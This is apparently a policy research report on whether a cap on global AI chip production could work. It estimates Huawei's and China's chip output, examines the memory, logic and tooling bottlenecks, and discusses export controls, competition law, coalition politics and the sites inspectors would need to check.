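Huawei designs China's best-selling AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Half of Huawei's total, 750,000 chips, is the Ascend 950PR, which is for inference. That number is Huawei's reported target, which also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

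Ascend chips are also slower than Nvidia's. The 950PR and its sister chip, the 950DT, calculate about half as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, and the older 910C is about 80% as fast on paper. Applying those speeds to Epoch AI's estimates for each model gives this breakdown:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
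| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei's chips would supply 2.5% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026, and the 950PRs alone 1.1%, if the world makes about 35 million H100-equivalents that year. That total assumes Nvidia keeps its share of the market. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, and Voronoi's *Ranked*, which counts the five largest designers, puts Nvidia's share of new computing power at 65.5% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and extending Voronoi's figures at that rate gives a similar total of 33 million.

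Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Huawei shipped 812,000 in 2025, about half of all domestic shipments. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at 80% when measured by computing power. Dividing Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents by these two shares gives 1.1 to 1.8 million for China as a whole, or 3 to 5% of the world total.

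China's true share could be lower or higher. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) expected Huawei to produce under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or under 2% of the world's total. If Huawei instead produces 6% as much as Nvidia, the top of Epoch AI's range, and makes only half of China's computing power, China's share would be about 8%. Estimates of Chinese output have differed widely before. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Epoch AI now estimates for Huawei alone.

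These shares also overstate the Ascends' contribution somewhat, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of each chip. McGuire notes that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C to be 60% as good as an H100 in practice, not 80%.

### What would be left without foreign memory

If foreign memory makers complied and smuggling stopped, Huawei would be left with the 950PRs and the 950DTs that use Chinese HBM. In 2026 these come to 990,000 chips, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1.4% of world output. Adding an allowance for other Chinese designers, as before, brings the share to 2 or 3%.

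The 910Cs in the table depend largely on HBM that Chinese firms bought before the American controls of December 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, puts the stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so it would matter little to a cap that began in 2027. But a cap announced a month in advance could set off a similar rush.

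Smuggling is harder to estimate. Epoch AI infers the amount from unusual revenue at two Asian distributors and calls the result highly speculative. CNews, citing a Reuters report from September 2026, says Chinese companies still get advanced HBM made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron on the grey market. If such leaks continued, more supply would escape the cap even if every foreign memory maker promised to comply.

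A remainder of 2 or 3% would barely affect a cap on the world's total computing power, but it could matter much more to an agreement that also limits training. At 30% utilisation, the 950DTs with Chinese HBM, equivalent to 120,000 H100s, could together perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about eight hours.

### Logic: SMIC and Huawei's fabs

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the country's advanced logic chips. Without EUV machines, it must use DUV machines to print the finest patterns in several passes, which slows production and makes errors more likely. TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of the dies made on N+3, the 7 nm-class process SMIC uses for the Ascend 950PR, work. An older process, N+2, has better yields, but many Chinese chip designers compete for its capacity. JP Morgan estimates, cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about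 eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes.

Even so, logic production does not seem to be Huawei's bottleneck. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 mm², and a wafer fits about 140 such dies. At a 20% yield, one wafer supplies about 14 chips, so the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take a little over 6,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues' conservative forecast for SMIC's advanced capacity is 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 80,000 a year later. It is unclear how much of that capacity can run N+3, but the Ascend 950s would need only about a tenth of the total.

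Huawei also has its own network of fabs, some of them held through shell companies. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reporting that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware counts two new plants dedicated to Huawei and says their ownership is unclear.

Patel and colleagues estimated that China could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory had not been in short supply. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of this year's world output.

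### Memory: CXMT and Huawei's unnamed supplier

HBM production is the bottleneck in China's supply of chips suited to training. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has three fabs that can each produce around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Most of that output is ordinary DRAM. CXMT has sent samples of its HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the stacks performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

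CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, at a cost of at least $2.5 billion. The foundry XMC has been building a smaller HBM line since early 2024, but no one has confirmed any production there. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM depends on both firms, so it could be too high. In 2025, Patel and colleagues similarly forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

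Huawei says it has developed two kinds of HBM, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but it does not say who makes them. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM and thinks it is closer to LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and a purported photograph shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. If the 950PR does contain HBM, either China makes far more of it than analysts believe or a foreign source is still supplying it.

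Huawei's apparent switch to LPDDR shows how quickly a designer can work around a memory shortage. Half of Huawei's planned output is a chip designed for the part of inference that needs the least bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

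A lack of HBM would therefore not stop Huawei from making more chips like the 950PR, as long as CXMT could supply the memory and customers wanted the chips. The supply of logic dies would then limit output to roughly the 4 million H100-equivalents a year that Patel and colleagues' forecast implies. That is a reasonable upper bound on the remainder for the next year or so. Most of the extra chips would be poor for training, where China still depends on Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes the same split.

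### Packaging and tools

Packaging is one of China's stronger stages of chipmaking. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack HBM. China is weaker in dense packaging of the CoWoS type, which TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists with advanced logic and HBM as technologies to which China's access "remains severely constrained".

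Packaging will also become harder. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in 2027 and again in 2028 while SMIC's process barely improves, so Huawei will have to put more silicon into each package. A larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more logic and memory. Domestic packaging could become a second constraint just as the HBM shortage eases.

Over time, foreign compliance would restrict China most by limiting its access to chipmaking tools. SMIC can make 7 nm-class chips on DUV machines that ASML is still allowed to sell to China, and CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, when it expected sanctions. Japanese toolmakers have kept selling equipment to China after the United States restricted its own firms. If Japan and the Netherlands joined a cap, these sales would stop. Patel and colleagues report that some key suppliers earn well over 40%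 of their revenue in China, so they would lose a great deal of business.

But some important toolmakers are outside the five countries. Epoch AI lists only one main maker of machines that bond whole wafers face to face, Austria's EV Group. EV Group and Germany's SUSS MicroTec also make the equipment that holds wafers in place while they are ground thin for stacking. Chipmakers in China may still buy most of these bonding tools under current export controls, and Chinese toolmakers are working on replacements. Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026, and the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion.

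Lithography will take longer. Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced machines to arrive until after 2030, which would keep SMIC's chips no more advanced than the equivalent of 5 nm until then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A chipmaker would need many reliable machines to use EUV in volume, and ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to that point.

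### How the remainder could grow by 2030

Using SemiAnalysis estimates, Epoch AI projects that CXMT will increase the DRAM wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028 and all of XMC's, as Epoch AI assumes, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents that year with Chinese HBM alone. If other designers used the rest equally well, China's total would be about 1.5 million.

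Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 output at about 1% of Nvidia's because it expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia would not grow that much under a cap. If the complying firms stayed at the 2026 level of about 35 million, Huawei's 2028 output would equal 3% of theirs and China's would equal 4%, not counting chips that use LPDDR memory.

The difference becomes much larger in 2030. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but a third to a half of the world's 2026 output. To keep the world total at 35 million, the complying firms would have to cut their production to between 17 and 23 million.

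| Chips made outside the cap | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei in 2026, without foreign HBM | 0.5 million | 1.4% |
| All of China in 2026, without foreign HBM | 0.6–1.0 million | 2–3% |
| All of China in 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1.5 million | 4% |
| China in 2026, if memory were not short | 4 million | 11% |
| Huawei in 2030, optimistic scenario | 12–18 million | 34–51% |

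The 2030 estimate is very rough. It assumes far more DRAM capacity than the 1.4 million wafers a month that some analysts expect, and it uses guesses for the speed and memory of a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. It also doesn't assume that foreign toolmakers have stopped selling to China. If they stopped, Chinese firms would have to equip much of the new capacity with domestic or stockpiled machines, and the remainder would probably be a good deal smaller. Toolmakers' compliance therefore matters more for containing the remainder in 2030 than in 2027.

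Smuggling could have nearly as large an effect. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. But a cap would raise the price smugglers could charge.

### How many firms China would add

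If China joined the cap, a regulator would need only the Chinese firms at one stage. The number of extra firms depends on which stage the regulator chooses:

| Stage | Chinese firms to add first | Firms that may matter later |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC | Operators of Huawei-linked fabs |
| HBM | CXMT | XMC, YMTC |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Smaller assembly firms |

Adding CXMT to the three foreign memory makers would bring the total to four, and perhaps six by 2030. YMTC, which specialises in flash memory, has set aside roughly half of a new fab for DRAM and is reportedly developing HBM. Two smaller DRAM makers, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure, use much older processes, and an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware doubts that SwaySure could make HBM with its process.

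A memory cap that covered only HBM would miss the 950PR, if Epoch AI is right about its memory. A cap on China's logic production would cover every kind of AI chip, and would add only SMIC and whoever runs Huawei's fabs to the firms that would have to comply. As at TSMC, the cap would have to apply specifically to AI wafers.

### Would a cap create its own competitors?

A cap would make AI chips scarcer, and scarcity has already enriched the firms most likely to undermine a cap. CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of $785 million in the same period a year earlier, because DRAM prices had soared. It is now building two more fabs and negotiating funds for a third. Together, the three could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. According to CNews, the prices of Chinese AI chips also rose by 20 to 50% in two months, and a card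 with a 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000.

A cap on HBM would ease the shortage of ordinary DRAM, CXMT's main product, and so probably lower its price. A cap on TSMC's AI wafers would instead make every AI chip more valuable, including Huawei's.

Even without a cap, China has strong reasons to build its own supply. American controls restrict what it can buy, and the Chinese government has pressed companies to use domestic chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers will have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025. If a cap cut off that remaining foreign supply, Chinese chipmakers would face somewhat more pressure to expand, but they already cannot meet demand at home.

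The larger new incentive would come from foreign demand. Few foreign companies want Huawei's Ascend chips while they can get Nvidia's, but if a cap left them short, some would buy whatever was available. Huawei could then charge higher prices and finance new fabs with export revenue. Countries inside the cap could limit this by refusing to import Chinese AI chips, but that would worsen their own shortage.

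Even well-funded chipmakers need years to add production. Experienced firms can build fabs in about two years. YMTC, for example, registered its third in September 2025 and expects about 50,000 wafers a month from it by 2027. Newcomers take longer. SwaySure was founded in March 2022 with state investment and still hasn't finished its first production line.

Japan's Rapidus is the best-known new entrant in advanced logic. Founded in 2022 with government backing and technology from IBM, it produced its first 2 nm test transistors at a plant in Hokkaido in July 2025 and planned to start volume production in 2027. Even with this support and access to ASML's machines, it will have needed about five years to start volume production, and probably more to reach good yields. Because Rapidus is in Japan, the cap would cover it in this scenario. It would add one firm to those that have to comply, and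 would add to the supply outside the cap only if it refused.

A new entrant in a country outside the cap would have none of those advantages. If the complying countries withheld equipment, the entrant would have to rely on second-hand machines or on Chinese toolmakers that can't yet replace ASML. Therefore, for at least five years, the uncapped supply would come mostly from Chinese firms that already make chips or memory.

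### Could someone build a secret fab?

A firm or government could also try to avoid the cap by using a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible for frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build covertly, and they expect that to remain true for some years. Their conclusion is a judgement, since they don't estimate the size of the smallest fab that could make these chips.

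Huawei's fabs support that judgement. The shell companies obscured who owned the plants, but analysts at SemiAnalysis still tracked the new cleanrooms and estimated how much Huawei was spending on equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret fabs become more feasible if violations come to require less computing power, since a smaller and less advanced plant would then be enough. At SMIC's yield of 14 chips per wafer, a line that processed only 1,000 wafers a month would make about 170,000 Ascend 950s a year, or some 85,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.25% of the world's 2026 output, too little to undermine a cap on total supply. But it could be enough for a serious violation of an agreement that also prohibited large training runs, provided that someone also obtained the memory, packaged the chips and hid the data centre.

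A data centre would probably be easier to hide than a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to conceal them. If someone does, they can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before controls on fabs do, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment to make secret fabs harder still.

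Diverting chips from a known plant has so far been a much easier way around controls than building a secret production line. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export rules, according to Patel and colleagues, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs, or more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The secret line in the example above would take about 13 years to make that many.

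## Who could make these firms comply?

The companies that matter most to a cap are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and, if the cap covers Chinese output, China. All six governments have laws for stopping chips, tools or materials from reaching particular foreign buyers, but none of those laws was written to limit how many AI chips the world makes.

| Government | Main firms under its law | Main law it could use now |
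|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, ASE | Foreign Trade Act |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Foreign Trade Act; Industrial Technology Protection Act |
| United States | Micron, Intel, Amkor, the chip designers, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Export Control Reform Act |
| Netherlands | ASML | EU dual-use regulation; national order on chipmaking equipment |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon, Ajinomoto, photoresist makers | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
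| China | SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, JCET | Export Control Law |

The number of governments needed depends on the stage of the supply chain. A cap on TSMC alone, which might hold for a year or two, needs only Taiwan. A longer cap on logic would also have to cover Samsung and Intel, so it needs South Korea and the United States as well. A cap on HBM needs only South Korea and the United States, where the three big makers are based. The logic cap would also need China once SMIC's output becomes too large to ignore, and the HBM cap would once CXMT's does. The Netherlands could stop the supply of new EUV machines by itself, and so could Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf make parts that ASML can't replace.

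Governments also have power over plants on their soil, whoever owns them. Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and SK Hynix has a large DRAM plant in China. A cap might therefore need help from a host government that the count of headquarters leaves out.

### Powers over production

Export laws apply when goods or know-how go abroad, so they do little to restrict a chip that a firm makes and sells at home. A few governments have broader powers. The American Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and production facilities for national defence, although Congress has to renew that power every few years. Presidents have mostly used the act to increase the supply of goods, and a chipmaker would probably sue if a president used it to limit supply.

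The Dutch government showed in 2025 how quickly a state can gain power over a chip company. On 30 September it invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. The order let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the minister suspended the order on 19 November. A government that tried to cap a firm's output could face similar retaliation if the firm had plants in another country that opposed the cap.

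China, one of two Asian governments that have held down output, sets yearly quotas for mining and refining rare earths. It dropped its export quotas after losing a World Trade Organization case in 2014, but kept the limits on production. Trade law forbids most export quotas, so a cap that applies equally to domestic and foreign buyers would be easier to defend than one that limits only exports.

The other case involved memory chips. After Japan signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1986, its trade ministry pressed the country's DRAM makers to cut production, and prices rose. Japan could make its own firms comply, but it had no power over Samsung, a South Korean firm outside the arrangement. Samsung gained most from the cuts, and the money it earned helped it become the largest DRAM maker by the early 1990s.

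### How American rules reach foreign plants

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can apply its export law to goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. The seller needs an American licence, even to ship a Taiwanese chip to China, if the sale meets two tests. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American software or technology, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the buyer or destination must be one specified in the rule, such as a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties.

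Nearly every advanced chip meets the production test, because fabs everywhere use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and designers use American software. A foreign firm that ignores the rule risks fines, prosecution and the loss of the machines, parts and service that its plants depend on.

The threat was enough to make TSMC give up Huawei, which accounted for about 14% of its revenue in 2019. The United States extended the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped shipping to it that September. TSMC's revenue in dollars still rose by about 31% in 2020 because other customers took the capacity.

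The rule is a weak way to cap supply because it covers only sales to the buyers and destinations it names. The United States could name more, but chips bound for American data centres need no export licence. Unless Washington limited American companies' purchases under another law, more chips would go to those companies.

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to a numerical limit. It would have required licences to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere outside a group of close allies. Most other countries could each have imported chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to comply. The framework would not have limited production anyway, since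 Nvidia could have sold every chip to buyers in the United States and allied countries.

### What export controls have achieved

Three cases show what governments can already get the chokepoint firms to do.

- **EUV machines.** The Dutch government gave ASML a licence in 2018 to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in mid-2019 without renewing it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.
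- **TSMC's Chinese customers.** In October 2024, TSMC told the Commerce Department that one of its chips had turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The department then sent TSMC a letter restricting shipments to China of certain advanced chips for AI, at 7 nm or below. According to press reports, TSMC suspended the shipments from 11 November. The department did not need to write a new regulation first.
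- **High-bandwidth memory.** On 2 December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM to China and applied the foreign direct product rule to memory from South Korea. Companies had until 31 December to comply.

In all three cases, governments got a dominant supplier to give up profitable sales, within weeks in the last two. But none of the measures reduced the supplier's production for other customers. ASML sold 26 EUV machines in 2019 and 42 in 2021. TSMC's foundry revenue grew 36% in the year after the letter, and American designers bought much of the HBM that China could no longer get.

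A supplier barred from exporting to one customer can sell to another, so it loses little. Under a cap, it would have to leave machines idle despite unmet demand. The export cases are therefore good evidence that these firms obey their governments, but weak evidence of how hard they would fight a cap.

### Why the firms could not agree a cap themselves

TSMC would probably break no American law if it decided alone to make fewer AI chips, because a company may generally choose how much to produce. European regulators, however, can act against a dominant firm that limits production in a way that harms consumers. If the three HBM makers agreed to restrict output, they would be forming a cartel, which is illegal under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. The European Union's treaty also expressly forbids agreements to limit or control production.

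Good intentions would not be a defence for memory makers who cut output because they feared advanced AI. In 1978, the US Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe, and the same objection would apply to the memory makers.

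These firms also have a record of price fixing. The Department of Justice (2005) charged Samsung with conspiring to fix the price of DRAM from April 1999 to June 2002. Samsung was fined $300 million, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, $185 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). Germany's Infineon paid $160 million, and Japan's Elpida, which Micron later bought, agreed to pay $84 million. Several South Korean executives went to jail in the United States for five to eight months. Micron also took part but received immunity for cooperating, according to Infobae's *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026).

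The conspirators told each other what they had sold to particular customers, so each could check that the others were keeping to the agreed prices. A supply cap would need much the same information, but to stay within the law, the firms would have to give it to a regulator without sharing it with one another.

Private plaintiffs can bring the memory makers back to court without the American government. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* reports that 17 consumers and small businesses sued the three companies in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. They accuse the companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM by cutting production from late 2022, moving capacity to HBM and abandoning older products. Prices rose by 697% in 18 months, according to the complaint, yet none of the three expanded ordinary production much.

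MLex (2026) reports that the companies replied that the plaintiffs were repeating claims an appeals court had already rejected. Judge Noël Wise disagreed on 14 November and let the case continue. Her ruling establishes only that the plaintiffs have alleged enough to proceed, not that the companies colluded. The companies' formal answers are due on 7 December.

American law allows competitors to watch each other and make similar decisions, so plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must show something more. According to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), Wise found that the move to HBM was not enough by itself, because HBM was more profitable. She gave more weight to allegations that the companies locked in long HBM contracts and that Samsung and SK Hynix refused similarly long contracts to major DRAM customers. She also found it suspicious that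 in January 2026 all three allegedly began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them. Wise compared the alleged conduct to hawks flying in formation, which they don't normally do.

If three memory makers all held back HBM during a shortage, they would raise the same suspicion, even if each had decided alone. Their lawyers would almost certainly want a government order before the companies held back supply.

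A government order would help a great deal in protecting the firms from competition claims. In 2013, an American jury found Chinese vitamin C makers liable for fixing prices and limiting exports. The makers said Chinese law had required it, and in 2021 an appeals court threw out the verdict out of respect for China's regulation of its own exporters. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, has a similar advantage because governments manage it rather than oil companies, as CORE Econ's *How competition works* points out. The Defense Production Act also gives American companies a defence against competition claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. A cap might qualify, though nobody has tested that.

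Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain, because they are under foreign or state control, and that governments must use export controls and industrial policy instead. Competition law is largely unable to break up a foreign monopoly, but the DRAM convictions show that American prosecutors can punish foreign firms for agreeing to restrict competition.

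### Are small numbers an advantage?

Economists have long expected a few firms to cooperate more easily than many. Selten (1973), in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*, derived this result from a model in which identical firms with constant unit costs choose how much to make and whether to join an agreement on quotas. The price falls in a straight line as total output rises. In this model, four firms are few enough to cooperate easily, but six are too many.

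A short calculation shows why the threshold is there. Suppose a cartel of all the firms in a market would earn a profit of 100, split equally, and its members can bind themselves to their quotas. If one firm stays out, the others still maximize their profit by producing the same total as the full cartel would. The outsider then produces half that amount, which halves the profit on each unit, and earns 25. In a market of three, each firm earns 33 inside the cartel and 25 outside, so all of them stay in. With four firms, each earns 25 either way. With six, a member earns less than 17, so it would earn more by leaving.

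By that standard, three memory makers are few. But they are not identical. If quotas followed their revenue shares in mid-2026, Micron would get 18, less than the 25 it could earn outside the cartel, so it would probably ask for a quota of at least a quarter. The model also describes a cartel that sets output to maximise profit, whereas a regulator might set a far lower cap. Finally, quotas in the model are binding, and chipmakers would need a government to make theirs so.

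A small group is easier to assemble, but each member can do more damage by refusing. If a cap needs the support of all three parties, each can demand concessions worth up to the cap's full value to the other two, and the combined demands may be more than the parties are willing to concede. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could block a cap alone.

Covering more than one stage would weaken some of these vetoes. If Taiwan refused to cap TSMC, the organisers could fall back on capping memory, which for now requires only South Korea and the United States to cooperate. Those two countries are harder to do without, because each has a major memory maker and a foundry that could replace part of TSMC's output. After about 2028, either could therefore undermine a cap at both stages. The United States can also put pressure on the other countries through its toolmakers.

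Taiwan would probably want a security guarantee in return for agreeing to a cap. Many people there regard the world's dependence on TSMC as protection against a Chinese attack, so a cap that made the company less important would seem dangerous. Most countries also don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as a province, so a treaty led by China could hardly list it as an ordinary member. Taiwan could still take part in other ways. It already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and international inspectors visit its nuclear plants.

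Companies would want to be paid for complying, and the United States has paid chipmakers to limit their expansion before. Firms that took grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, including TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had to agree not to expand advanced production in China by more than 5% for ten years. A cap might cost the memory makers less than they fear. If output halved and the price more than doubled, their revenue would rise, and the AI companies buying the memory would bear the cost. Sastry and colleagues doubted that firms with so much market power would gain from a quota, but executives at the memory makers once risked prison to keep prices up.

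### Could a coalition short of the whole world be enough?

Scher and colleagues say that a halt to dangerous AI development must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. But they think the United States and China could start with a much smaller group of countries and persuade or pressure the rest to join.

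In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team defends that view, arguing that countries outside the agreement would lack the chips to do much harm. If China, the United States and its close allies all joined, nobody else could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would offer newcomers access to computing for approved uses. They would punish holdouts with trade restrictions and, if one tried to build superintelligence, with sabotage.

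The argument works better for a cap on production than for a ban on dangerous AI. A training run needs only one data centre, which could be almost anywhere, while making advanced AI chips takes plants and suppliers that a newcomer would need years to assemble. If Brazil or Nigeria stayed outside a production cap, world output would be the same. The coalition needs the countries that have the plants, and perhaps Germany and Austria for their chipmaking tools.

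MIRI's team concedes that monitoring countries outside the coalition would cost money, and that small countries might not want to share the bill. It also concedes that researchers could move abroad, and that firms outside could undercut those inside, which would lobby their governments against joining. Better algorithms could also let outsiders do more with fewer chips, though the team thinks it would take many years for that to cancel out the coalition's advantage. A production cap avoids part of the monitoring cost, because most countries have no relevant plants. Staff moving abroad would still be a problem. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, and a cap would make such people more valuable.

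The outcome then depends on whether China is in the coalition. Very little production would remain outside a coalition that included China, but if China stayed out, the remainder would be small at first and could be large by 2030. The team's other remedy, disrupting prohibited projects by force if necessary, is hardly an option against a nuclear-armed state with a large chip industry. A cap without China might hold for a few years, but a permanent one would need China's agreement, and China would want a reason to stop expanding while it is still behind.

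### Does any government support a cap?

No government appears to have endorsed a limit on world AI chip output as of November 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. They cite a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence, but signing it does not commit anyone to limiting chip output.

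Governments have been spending heavily to increase chip production. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for plants in the United States, Japan is financing the chipmaker Rapidus, and in 2024 China created its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Officials who wanted a cap would have to reverse these policies during a shortage, when voters are already paying more for phones and PCs.

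## What would inspectors have to check at the plants?

If governments agreed on a cap, each would want proof that the others' firms were complying. Inspectors would need access to about 35 sites in seven countries and would have to follow each chip from the blank wafer to the data centre. Counting the chips is probably feasible, because each one needs parts from several firms whose records must match, but confirming who ends up with them is harder.

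### How many plants are there?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They don't name the plants, and one of their two sources is TSMC's list of its own fabs. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) says that fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips at 14 nm or below. Both figures count only the fabs that process wafers, not the plants that handle later steps such as packaging.

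There is no official list of all the plants. The table below is an estimate for late 2026, based on sites that companies have announced or analysts have reported. All of a company's plants in one city count as one site.

| Stage | Country | Sites | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Taiwan | TSMC in Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung | 4 |
| Logic | United States | TSMC in Phoenix; Samsung in Taylor; Intel in Chandler and Hillsboro | 4 |
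| Logic | South Korea | Samsung in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek | 2 |
| Logic | China | SMIC in Shanghai; Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen | 2 |
| Logic | Ireland | Intel in Leixlip | 1 |
| HBM | South Korea | SK Hynix in Icheon and Cheongju; Samsung in Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek and Cheonan | 5 |
| HBM | China | CXMT in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai; XMC in Wuhan | 4 |
| HBM | Taiwan | Micron in Taichung and Taoyuan | 2 |
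| HBM | Japan | Micron in Hiroshima | 1 |
| Packaging | Taiwan | TSMC in Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan; ASE in Kaohsiung; SPIL in Taichung | 7 |
| Packaging | China | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, at least one each | 3 |
| Packaging | South Korea | Samsung in Cheonan; Amkor in Incheon | 2 |
| Packaging | United States | Intel in Rio Rancho | 1 |
| Packaging | Malaysia | Intel in Penang | 1 |

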